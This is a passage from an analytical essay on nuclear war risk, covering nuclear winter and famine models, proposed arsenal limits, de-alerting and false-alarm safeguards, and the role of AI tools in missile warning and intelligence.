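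2. **Soot rises.** Rain soon clears soot from the lower atmosphere. In the stratosphere, which begins 16 to 19 kilometers above India and Pakistan and lower down nearer the poles, there is no rain and soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which lifts them further. Smoke from Canadian wildfires rose this way in 2017, though it held less than a hundredth of the soot in even a small war scenario.
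3. **The surface cools.** The soot blocks sunlight, so temperatures and rainfall drop. It also heats the upper stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone.
4. **Harvests fail.** In a 2014 model by Mills and colleagues, which Hess describes, killing frosts shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days.

The 2025 review cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Xia's team modeled how six amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. The first five rows below describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain.

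| Soot (million metric tons) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

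Farmland cools by up to 1.5°C in the smallest war and almost 15°C in the largest. Calories from the main crops fall by 7 percent in the smallest and about 90 percent in the largest. The smallest war leaves about 4 percent of the model's population (6.7 billion, the 2010 figure) without food, and the next smallest leaves 14 percent. On these estimates, a war crosses the stricter threshold for global catastrophe at between 100 and 250 small weapons, if all of them hit cities.

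The famine figures depend heavily on what people do after the war. In the model, countries stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year and don't switch to hardier crops. People eat half the grain that now feeds animals. Each country feeds as many people as it can, and the rest get nothing. By a similar calculation, stopping trade in a normal year, with no change in the use of grain, would leave about 5 percent of people, or some 350 million, without food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, so the end of trade may account for more of the 255 million than the cold does.

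Using and sharing food differently could prevent much of the famine after a regional war. If people ate all the grain that now feeds animals, wasted nothing at home and divided food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even if the war produced 47 million tons of soot. In the largest case, eating all the food that households now waste would still leave 5.1 billion people with nothing.

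### Does the smoke rise high enough?

Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, dispute that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modeled the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. Mills and colleagues had started their model with 5 million tons of soot at a height of 9 to 13.5 kilometers, and sunlight carried most of it into the stratosphere within weeks. The Los Alamos team also simulated the fireballs and fires. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometers, where weather could remove it. The team found no nuclear winter, only slight cooling that was detectable for at most five years.

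When they put 5 million tons of soot at the height Mills had assumed, their climate results resembled the earlier ones. The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot would do once it was high enough, but disagree about the fires.

Alan Robock, a Rutgers University climate scientist who worked on the famine estimates, and two colleagues objected that the Los Alamos model had never produced a firestorm. According to Hess, they pointed out that it used a suburb of Atlanta in place of a South Asian city. They calculated that the suburb had 0.14 to 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimeter, below the 4 grams a firestorm needs. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes of burning, although the wartime firestorms lasted for hours. It used dry air, but in moist air, water vapor condenses as the smoke rises and releases heat that lifts the smoke higher.

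In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team reported new simulations with more fuel, including one with a fuel load that Hess puts at 72 grams per square centimeter. They argued that a short simulation was enough because most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes early in a fire. They accepted that their simulations had not produced a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings dominate. They also agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research.

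Later research on moisture favors Robock's side. A plume of dry air must be about 60°C hotter than its surroundings a kilometer above the ground to reach the tropical stratosphere, and simulated firestorms produce half that difference or less. With moisture added, simulated plumes do reach the stratosphere. But moisture can also wash soot out of a plume, and it doesn't address the objection that concrete doesn't burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) included moisture and reported an intermediate result. In its simulations, the climate effects lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations, and depended on how much fuel the cities held.

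The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, covers every step from explosions to hunger but includes no modeling of its own and leaves out fallout. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond to shortages. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios, with 1, 150, 400 or 2,000 warheads. The trade publication Exchange Monitor, in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, reports that the committee wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases.

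Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. According to Ross, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgment. That is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but the university scientists have policy preferences too, and neither side's motives are evidence of how much of Karachi would burn. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Until there is better data on the fuel in modern cities, the famine figures are best read as estimates of what could happen if cities burned as Hiroshima did.

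### Why harm does not keep pace with warheads

In Xia's table, doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 raises the number of people without food by only a fifth. Going from 500 to 4,400 weapons, almost nine times as many, roughly doubles the number without food. The comparison is rough because the 4,400-weapon war hits different countries, but it suggests that the first few hundred weapons could leave nearly half as many people without food as several thousand would.

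An attacker aiming at cities would presumably hit the largest and densest first, so later weapons would fall on smaller towns or on places that had already burned. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that the 51st detonation would do between a fifth and half as much damage as the fifth.

Each added layer of soot also blocks less sunlight than the one before. If one layer blocks half the light, a second identical layer blocks half of what remains, or a quarter of the original. In the famine model, 30 times as much soot blocks only 13 times as much sunlight from farmland. The death toll also has a ceiling because the population is finite.

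At the low end, however, harm rises faster than the number of weapons. Going from 100 to 250 weapons of 15 kilotons multiplies the number of people without food by 3.6, though the two scenarios are set in different years. If this pattern is right, halving an arsenal of several thousand would reduce the harm less than people might expect, and cutting to the low hundreds would reduce it most. Cuts that deep are also the most likely to leave a force vulnerable to a first strike.

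Yield and targets matter as much as the number of weapons. With 250 weapons, reducing the yield of each from 100 to 15 kilotons lowers the number of people without food from 2.1 billion to 926 million, a larger reduction than halving the number of weapons from 500 to 250 achieves. In the model, every weapon hits a city. A thousand warheads aimed at remote missile silos might put less soot into the stratosphere than a hundred aimed at cities, although explosions on the ground would spread more fallout.

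A cut therefore limits the harm only if it reduces what a country could fire at places that burn. Dismantling retired warheads would not do that. The largest war in the table uses 4,400 weapons, more than the roughly 3,600 that the United States and Russia now keep on missiles or at operational bases. The National Academies committee thought it more realistic to assume that countries would use about half of their arsenals, and its largest scenario has fewer than half as many weapons as the largest war in the table.

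### Limits of 100 or 300

Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, propose a limit of 100 warheads per country. They ask how many warheads a country could use before its own attack harmed it too much to be in its interest, even if nobody retaliated. They count only the harm to the attacker from the climate cooling its attack would cause, and choose optimistic assumptions where the facts are unknown. They then check whether the attacker could feed itself without trade or industry, and whether a small force could still deter the most populous country. They conclude that 100 warheads are enough for deterrence, and that using more would severely damage even a well-placed attacker.

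The optimistic assumptions strengthen this argument, because more realistic ones should give a lower limit. But the argument still depends on city fires putting soot into the stratosphere. If Los Alamos is right about concrete cities, an attacker could use more than 100 weapons without causing a famine at home.

The 100-weapon limit also protects the attacker better than it protects everyone else. If two countries each fired 100 weapons at cities, they would use 200 in total, close to the 250 in the war that leaves 926 million people without food. A country that wanted 100 warheads to survive an attack would need to own more than 100. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea are now below the limit.

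In the Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020), George Perkovich argues that governments, which have always asked how many weapons are enough to deter an enemy, should also ask "How much is too much?" He wants them to commission public studies of which numbers, yields and targets would risk a climate disaster, and to explain how their war plans would comply with the laws of war. As a starting point for debate, he suggests about 300 weapons per country, with the lowest yields that would suffice.

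Critics call such numbers arbitrary because nobody knows how few weapons would still deter. Perkovich answers that nobody can justify the present totals precisely either. He adds that the seven countries with smaller arsenals have not suffered the kind of major attack that nuclear weapons are meant to prevent, but concedes that they may not have had enemies willing and able to launch one. He also doubted that China would seek parity if the United States made deep cuts, but China has since built up its arsenal, which makes his view harder to rely on.

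Another objection is that a country with few weapons would aim them at civilians. Perkovich replies that hundreds of American and Russian warheads are already aimed at military targets in or near cities. Planners could keep the 300 most important targets on their present lists and add none. This answers the moral objection fairly well, but if most of those 300 targets were in cities, the famine model would still predict a global catastrophe, even with 15-kiloton weapons. A limit on numbers would therefore also need a rule against targeting cities. Robock and his colleague Owen Toon proposed both, with about 200 weapons each for the United States and Russia.

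### Trading likelihood against severity

Smaller arsenals could reduce the chance of a global catastrophe even if they made war more likely. In this invented example, the chance of war is 1 percent a year and half of all such wars would become global catastrophes, so the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent. If cuts lower the share of wars that become catastrophes from 50 to 10 percent, and war is no more likely than before, the annual chance of catastrophe falls to 0.1 percent. The chance of war would have to rise fivefold, to 5 percent a year, to cancel the gain.

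The benefit of a smaller cut is much easier to lose. If the cut lowered the share only from 50 to 40 percent, a rise in the chance of war from 1 to 1.25 percent would cancel the benefit. If several hundred weapons can do nearly half the damage of several thousand, some treaties that sound ambitious may be closer to this case.

Counting only catastrophes also makes cuts look slightly better than they are, because smaller wars kill people too. Suppose a catastrophic war kills 2 billion people and any other nuclear war kills 50 million. The average war then kills 1,025 million people before the deep cut and 245 million after it. The chance of war would only have to rise to about 4.2 times its original level, instead of five times, to cancel the gain.

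Nobody could measure a fivefold rise in the annual chance of war, because published estimates of that chance differ by far more than a factor of five. Governments would have to judge from the details of a cut whether it was likely to make war that much more probable. A cut probably would not if it kept submarines safe at sea, but it might if it left a few exposed silos facing a well-armed rival.

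### Would leaders use less terrible weapons more readily?

If leaders hold back from nuclear war partly because it would be so terrible, making it less terrible could make them readier to start one. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster and lose some of the safety the brakes were meant to provide.

Some evidence suggests that fear of the consequences influences decisions. Reagan and Gorbachev both cited environmental dangers among their reasons for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Perkovich reports that Russian military writers have cited nuclear winter as a reason to rule out full-scale nuclear strikes, while treating a few low-yield strikes as workable. This is close to what the objection predicts. The United States, the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, also did so when it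 had very few, but its enemy's inability to retaliate with nuclear weapons probably mattered much more.

Other evidence suggests that leaders and planners pay little attention to harm outside their own countries. In 2018 Putin acknowledged that a Russian retaliatory strike would be a global catastrophe, then asked, "what do we need a world for if there is no Russia in it?" Linton Brooks, who once ran the American nuclear weapons complex, told Perkovich that nuclear winter "has not come up in the circles in which I move". An Indian journalist who covers national security said much the same about India. Fear of a global famine does not restrain officials who never consider it, so removing the danger would hardly embolden them.

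Fewer weapons and weaker weapons may also affect leaders differently. A president deciding whether to attack a country with 300 secure warheads would still expect to lose dozens or hundreds of cities, and the prospect of losing even more seems unlikely to be what now deters leaders. Lower yields are a more serious worry because leaders might be more willing to use a small weapon than a large one on a remote military target. Perkovich answers that even a five-kiloton weapon would devastate a city, which is true, but the leader most tempted to use one would probably not be aiming at a city.

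The harm would also depend on what happened after the first use. Perkovich suggests that leaders with small forces may be more reluctant to take the first step, because they have few intermediate options, but may then use a large share of their weapons sooner. In theory, large arsenals offer more ways to keep a war limited. American war games suggest that leaders are reluctant to use nuclear weapons first. But General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said of a large exercise in 2018 that "it ends the same way every time", in global nuclear war. An exercise can't show what real leaders would do, but this one gives little reason to expect thousands of weapons to help keep a war small.

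Risk compensation should be weakest in a war that begins with a false alarm. Leaders would think the enemy had already chosen nuclear war, so they would not be deciding whether it was too terrible to start. Less destructive weapons might even make it easier for them to wait before retaliating, if they thought their country could survive the apparent attack.

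## Can changes in alert and warning reduce the risk without cuts?

A false alarm can start a war only if leaders act on it before anyone finds out that it is false. Governments can make that less likely without giving up any warheads. They can plan to wait for better evidence, make their missiles slower to launch, or avoid actions that look like an attack to the other side.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains why a false warning is harder to guard against than a rogue crew or a faulty launch circuit. Someone trying to launch without authority will probably do things that never happen in a proper launch, so designers can anticipate and block them. After a false warning, officers and equipment do exactly what they would do in a real attack, so no step in the sequence reveals the mistake.

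### Giving up launch on warning

A president could decide today, without telling anyone, never to launch before a warhead has exploded. Podvig thinks this would help but not be enough. The missiles could still leave their silos within minutes, and a leader who saw a report of a massive attack could reverse the decision just as quickly. He makes the same criticism of a 1994 agreement in which the United States and Russia removed targeting data from their strategic missiles.

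Some analysts answer that no leader would believe such a report while relations were calm. Podvig replies that a severe enough accident could change how relations looked, and that even good relations suffer sudden setbacks. He wrote this in 2006, when US-Russian relations were far better than they are now.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, wants the United States to remove all rapid-launch options from its nuclear plans. A president facing an alarm would then have no prepared order for an immediate launch. Officers could write a new plan, but they would be very unlikely to finish it in the ten minutes or less available after an alarm.

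### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting puts a delay between the order and the launch. An appeal published by Common Dreams (2015) urged President Obama to use a safety switch, already in every American missile silo, that keeps the missile from launching while maintenance workers are inside. A more drastic method is to take the warheads off the missiles and store them elsewhere, which takes longer to undo and is easier for another country to check.

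The main objection to de-alerting is that a crisis could set off a race to restore alert. Each side would see the other putting warheads back or sending crews to its silos, and would have trouble telling a precaution from preparations for an attack. Whoever finished first would briefly have usable missiles against an enemy with few or none. Leaders who feared losing the race might strike before the other side was ready. Podvig thinks this instability could in some circumstances be worse than the one de-alerting was meant to fix.

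The danger of a race to put missiles back on alert depends on how they were taken off it. If a country kept 100 warheads in four storage depots, a rival that got just eight warheads back onto its missiles could aim two at each depot. If each had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the rival would have an 85 percent chance of destroying all four depots. If the 100 warheads were instead on switched-off missiles in separate silos, eight attacking warheads could destroy at most eight of them. Storing warheads separately gives the longest delay and the most visible proof that missiles are off alert, but it also gives the winner of a race the most to gain.

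The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that if the United States removed rapid launch from its plans, it would have no reason to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis. It adds that submarines at sea could still retaliate, so an enemy that put its own missiles back on alert first could not disarm the country. This argument is good for the United States but weaker for Russia, which keeps more of its deterrent on land. Podvig reports that Russian officers had considered relying more on submarines but showed no sign of wanting to.

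*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls the reasoning behind high alert circular: "forces are on alert because there are forces on alert". It argues that governments could lower alert levels without causing instability, and that fears of instability are rooted in Cold War thinking. Those fears could still be correct despite their origin, and the governments concerned were not persuaded.

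A compromise popular in the early 2000s would have left about 500 warheads on alert on each side. Podvig found that fewer Russian missiles would survive a first strike against forces of that size than one against the forces of 2005. Moscow would have had as much reason as before to launch early, and several hundred warheads would still have been available to launch by mistake.

### De-alerting in secret

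Podvig's own proposal is to take missiles off alert without verification. A missile that is off alert cannot be launched by mistake, whether or not a rival can confirm its status. He suggests that the United States and Russia keep their entire forces off alert most of the time, return them to alert at times of their own choosing, and hide which state they are in. Neither side would see the other returning its forces to alert, so nothing would set off a race to do the same. An attacker could never know when the missiles were off alert and would have to assume that they were ready.

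Neither country would need a treaty, or even an announcement, to lower its alert level. Podvig considers bombers and patrolling submarines to be off high alert already, so only the land-based missiles would have to change. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* argues for a more open version, in which both governments publicly promise to de-alert part of their forces without offering any verification, so the promise would be useful only if they kept it.

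The weak point of taking missiles off alert secretly is that the secrecy might fail. Barrett and colleagues worry that one country might learn to detect the other's alert status first and be tempted to strike while its rival's missiles were off alert. They recommend that each country keep testing its concealment with teams playing the adversary. Podvig concedes that working out the details may require knowledge of command systems that is not public. Hidden de-alerting also doesn't reassure the other side, which must still plan for a force at full readiness.

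### What the Barrett model predicts

Barrett and colleagues used their fault-tree model of false alarms to test part-time de-alerting and a proposal to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast. The table gives the median annual probability of inadvertent war, which they rounded to one digit.

| Change | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
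| Both countries move them away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The results for lowered alert follow almost directly from the model's assumption that a country cannot respond to a false alarm while its alert is lowered. If both countries are off alert half the time, half the alarms can do no harm. If only one is, the risk falls by about a quarter. Podvig had proposed going further, with both countries staying off alert through every calm period and returning to alert only in a crisis. The risk would then match the Safe Calm version, with a median of 0.3 percent. Moving both sides' submarines as well would bring it down to 0.03 percent, a thirtieth of the original figure.

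Moving submarines farther from their targets would give officers more time to assess an alarm. In the model, missiles from the relocated submarines take as long to arrive as an ICBM. For American officers facing an apparent submarine attack in a crisis, the median decision time would rise from about 3 minutes to about 20, and the share of alarms they could not resolve in time would fall from around 40 percent to 0.3 percent.

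These figures include only the benefits, because the model assumes that the measures create no offsetting risks, such as a re-alerting race or a surprise attack by submarines that had quietly returned. Barrett and colleagues chose the two measures partly because they seemed unlikely to create such risks, and discussed possible risks separately. One is that a country might exploit its rival's belief that submarines would no longer attack from close range.

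The median also overstates the benefit of the submarine proposal. In the model, the extra time helps only with alarms that officers would otherwise fail to resolve during a crisis, and crises account for roughly half of the mean risk. Moving the submarines could therefore lower the mean from 2 percent to about 1 percent at best. The median falls further, by two-thirds, because many of the model's runs contain no serious alarms in calm periods.

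A more practical difficulty is that the whole benefit comes during a crisis, when officers would be least inclined to trust a promise about where submarines were. Barrett and colleagues specify that the other side must believe the submarines have moved, and say that verification may need more work. A navy could show afterwards where a submarine had been, but an officer judging an alarm needs to know where it is now, and submarines are designed to keep their location hidden.

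In 2006, according to Podvig, Russia's missile submarines were not near the American coast, and their missiles would have taken about 25 minutes to arrive. American submarines could fire from waters close to Russia and hit it in 15 minutes or less. If that is still true, the United States could provide most of the benefit by itself.

### Notices, hotlines and shared data

Advance notice of a missile test is among the easiest precautions to take, and it works before anyone has to judge an alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' warning of long-range ballistic missile launches. The warning also has to reach the officer at the screen, which probably did not happen with Norway's notice of its research rocket in 1995.

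Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. It is well suited to admitting an accident quickly, before the other side draws its own conclusions, but less useful for settling a false alarm. A leader who had launched an attack would also deny it, so a denial is weak evidence. A hotline also helps only if someone uses it, and India said nothing for two days after its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022.

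Sharing live warning data is more ambitious. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint data exchange center in Moscow. Supporters and opponents of de-alerting both favored cooperating on early warning, but eight years later the center still did not exist. Other proposals called for the United States to help Russia finish its radars and satellites, or for cameras and microphones beside missile silos to show that nothing had been launched.

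Podvig thought such schemes were as likely to cause an accident as to prevent one. They add parts and connections to systems that are already hard to understand. If a sensor beside a silo stopped transmitting, officers might suspect tampering. If one country's radars showed missiles that the other's data did not, they might suspect deception. In normal times a phone call would settle the matter, but nobody could count on that in a crisis.

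Podvig argued that repairing Russia's warning system could make it more dangerous, because operators who had learned to distrust it might start to believe its alarms. If a system gives one false alarm a year and officers believe one in a hundred, they are fooled about once a century. A better system that gives one false alarm a decade would fool them twice a century if they believed one in five. Podvig thought the American system might already have this problem because of its reputation for reliability.

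The case for better warning is that it can reassure leaders in a crisis that no attack is under way, which weakens the temptation to fire first. Podvig considered this a marginal benefit and suspected that leaders who thought they could manage a crisis would be more willing to enter one. His argument is convincing for live links between two countries' systems, where a mismatch could cause alarm, but much weaker for advance notices, which need no new connection to the warning network. Russia has since replaced much of the equipment he described. If he was right about trust, Russian officers may now be more willing to believe the new equipment's readings.

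### Where Russia, China and the United States stand

Russia's published doctrine has moved toward launch on warning, in response to ballistic missiles in 2020 and to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons in 2024. Podvig points out that neither text explicitly requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear. The wording seems to require a threat to Russia's sovereignty or territory, but this is unclear, probably on purpose.

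Podvig does not know how far the armed forces have built these statements into their procedures, but he is certain that a real move to do so would make false alarms more dangerous. The 2024 addition also widens the range of events that officers could mistake for grounds to launch, since a large conventional air raid might qualify.

China is working on a similar option, which American officials call early-warning counterstrike. The Pentagon's latest annual assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), says that China "probably made progress" on this capability in 2024 and will likely keep refining it and training for it through the decade, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the Pentagon's view that the missiles in more than 100 of China's new silos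 are "very likely intended to support" this capability. Erickson (2025) lists rapid launching in December 2024 among the signs of the new posture.

China kept its warheads and missiles apart for decades, which showed that a nuclear power could live with de-alerted forces. Its leaders now seem less comfortable with this, which is a bad sign for de-alerting, although the Pentagon is inferring their intentions from construction and training. China is also taking on the risk of false alarms while its warning system is new. The Soviet warning satellites produced their best-known false alarm nine months after entering service.

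The United States keeps the option of early launch but denies relying on it. In a policy document that Podvig quotes, officials wrote that the ability to launch early "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes and enhances deterrence". The document dates from 2006 or earlier, but American missile crews can still fire within minutes of an order.

Even a government that will not change its nuclear posture can check it for faults. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct them. A country can do this without negotiations or weakening its deterrent, but if it keeps the findings secret, outsiders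 cannot judge the quality of the review.

### Artificial intelligence in warning

American warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track missiles, and the armed forces are exploring newer AI for sorting the data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible uses. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a heat signal with those of known launches, or check a sensor's readings for signs of a fault.

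Such tools would have helped with some past alarms but not others. A good track filter might have recognized the rocket body that fell past Oregon in October 1979, and better analysis of infrared signals might have prevented the Soviet error of 1983. But the simulated attack of November 1979 might well have passed as real, and no filter on sensor data could have caught the June 1980 fault, because it was not in the sensors.

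Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train and test this software on data from missile tests, space launches and simulations. They can measure how well it dismisses familiar harmless events, but not how it would treat a real attack or a new kind of false alarm. Agahi adds that judging whether a launch is a threat takes an understanding of the political and military context, which AI may lack. Petrov's doubts in 1983 rested partly on that kind of understanding.

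Podvig's worry about trust applies here too. Defense One (2026) reports research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. Trained duty officers may be more skeptical than those people, but they would also face a ten-minute deadline, which the people in the research did not.

A government might automate to frighten its rivals as well as to improve accuracy. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, and found some evidence, not entirely consistent, that nuclear threats seem more credible when a machine would carry them out. They do not recommend building such a system.

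Although it was not a nuclear alert, an episode in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, showed how a machine's mistake can pass through a chain of people. Lillis and Cohen (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. According to the copy of the story on nuclear-news, the analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format that officers trust. Officials looked into the report's origins only just before the planned boarding.

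The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in September 2026 that keeping a human in charge of the launch decision is not enough if that person depends on AI for the assessment or has too little time to question it. It called for fail-safe reviews that identify where AI is used in nuclear systems and in the intelligence that feeds them. Reviewers could also check whether separate command posts would still have separate evidence. In June 1980 officers caught the error partly because their screens showed different information, and they might not have caught it if one program had written the same summary for all of them.
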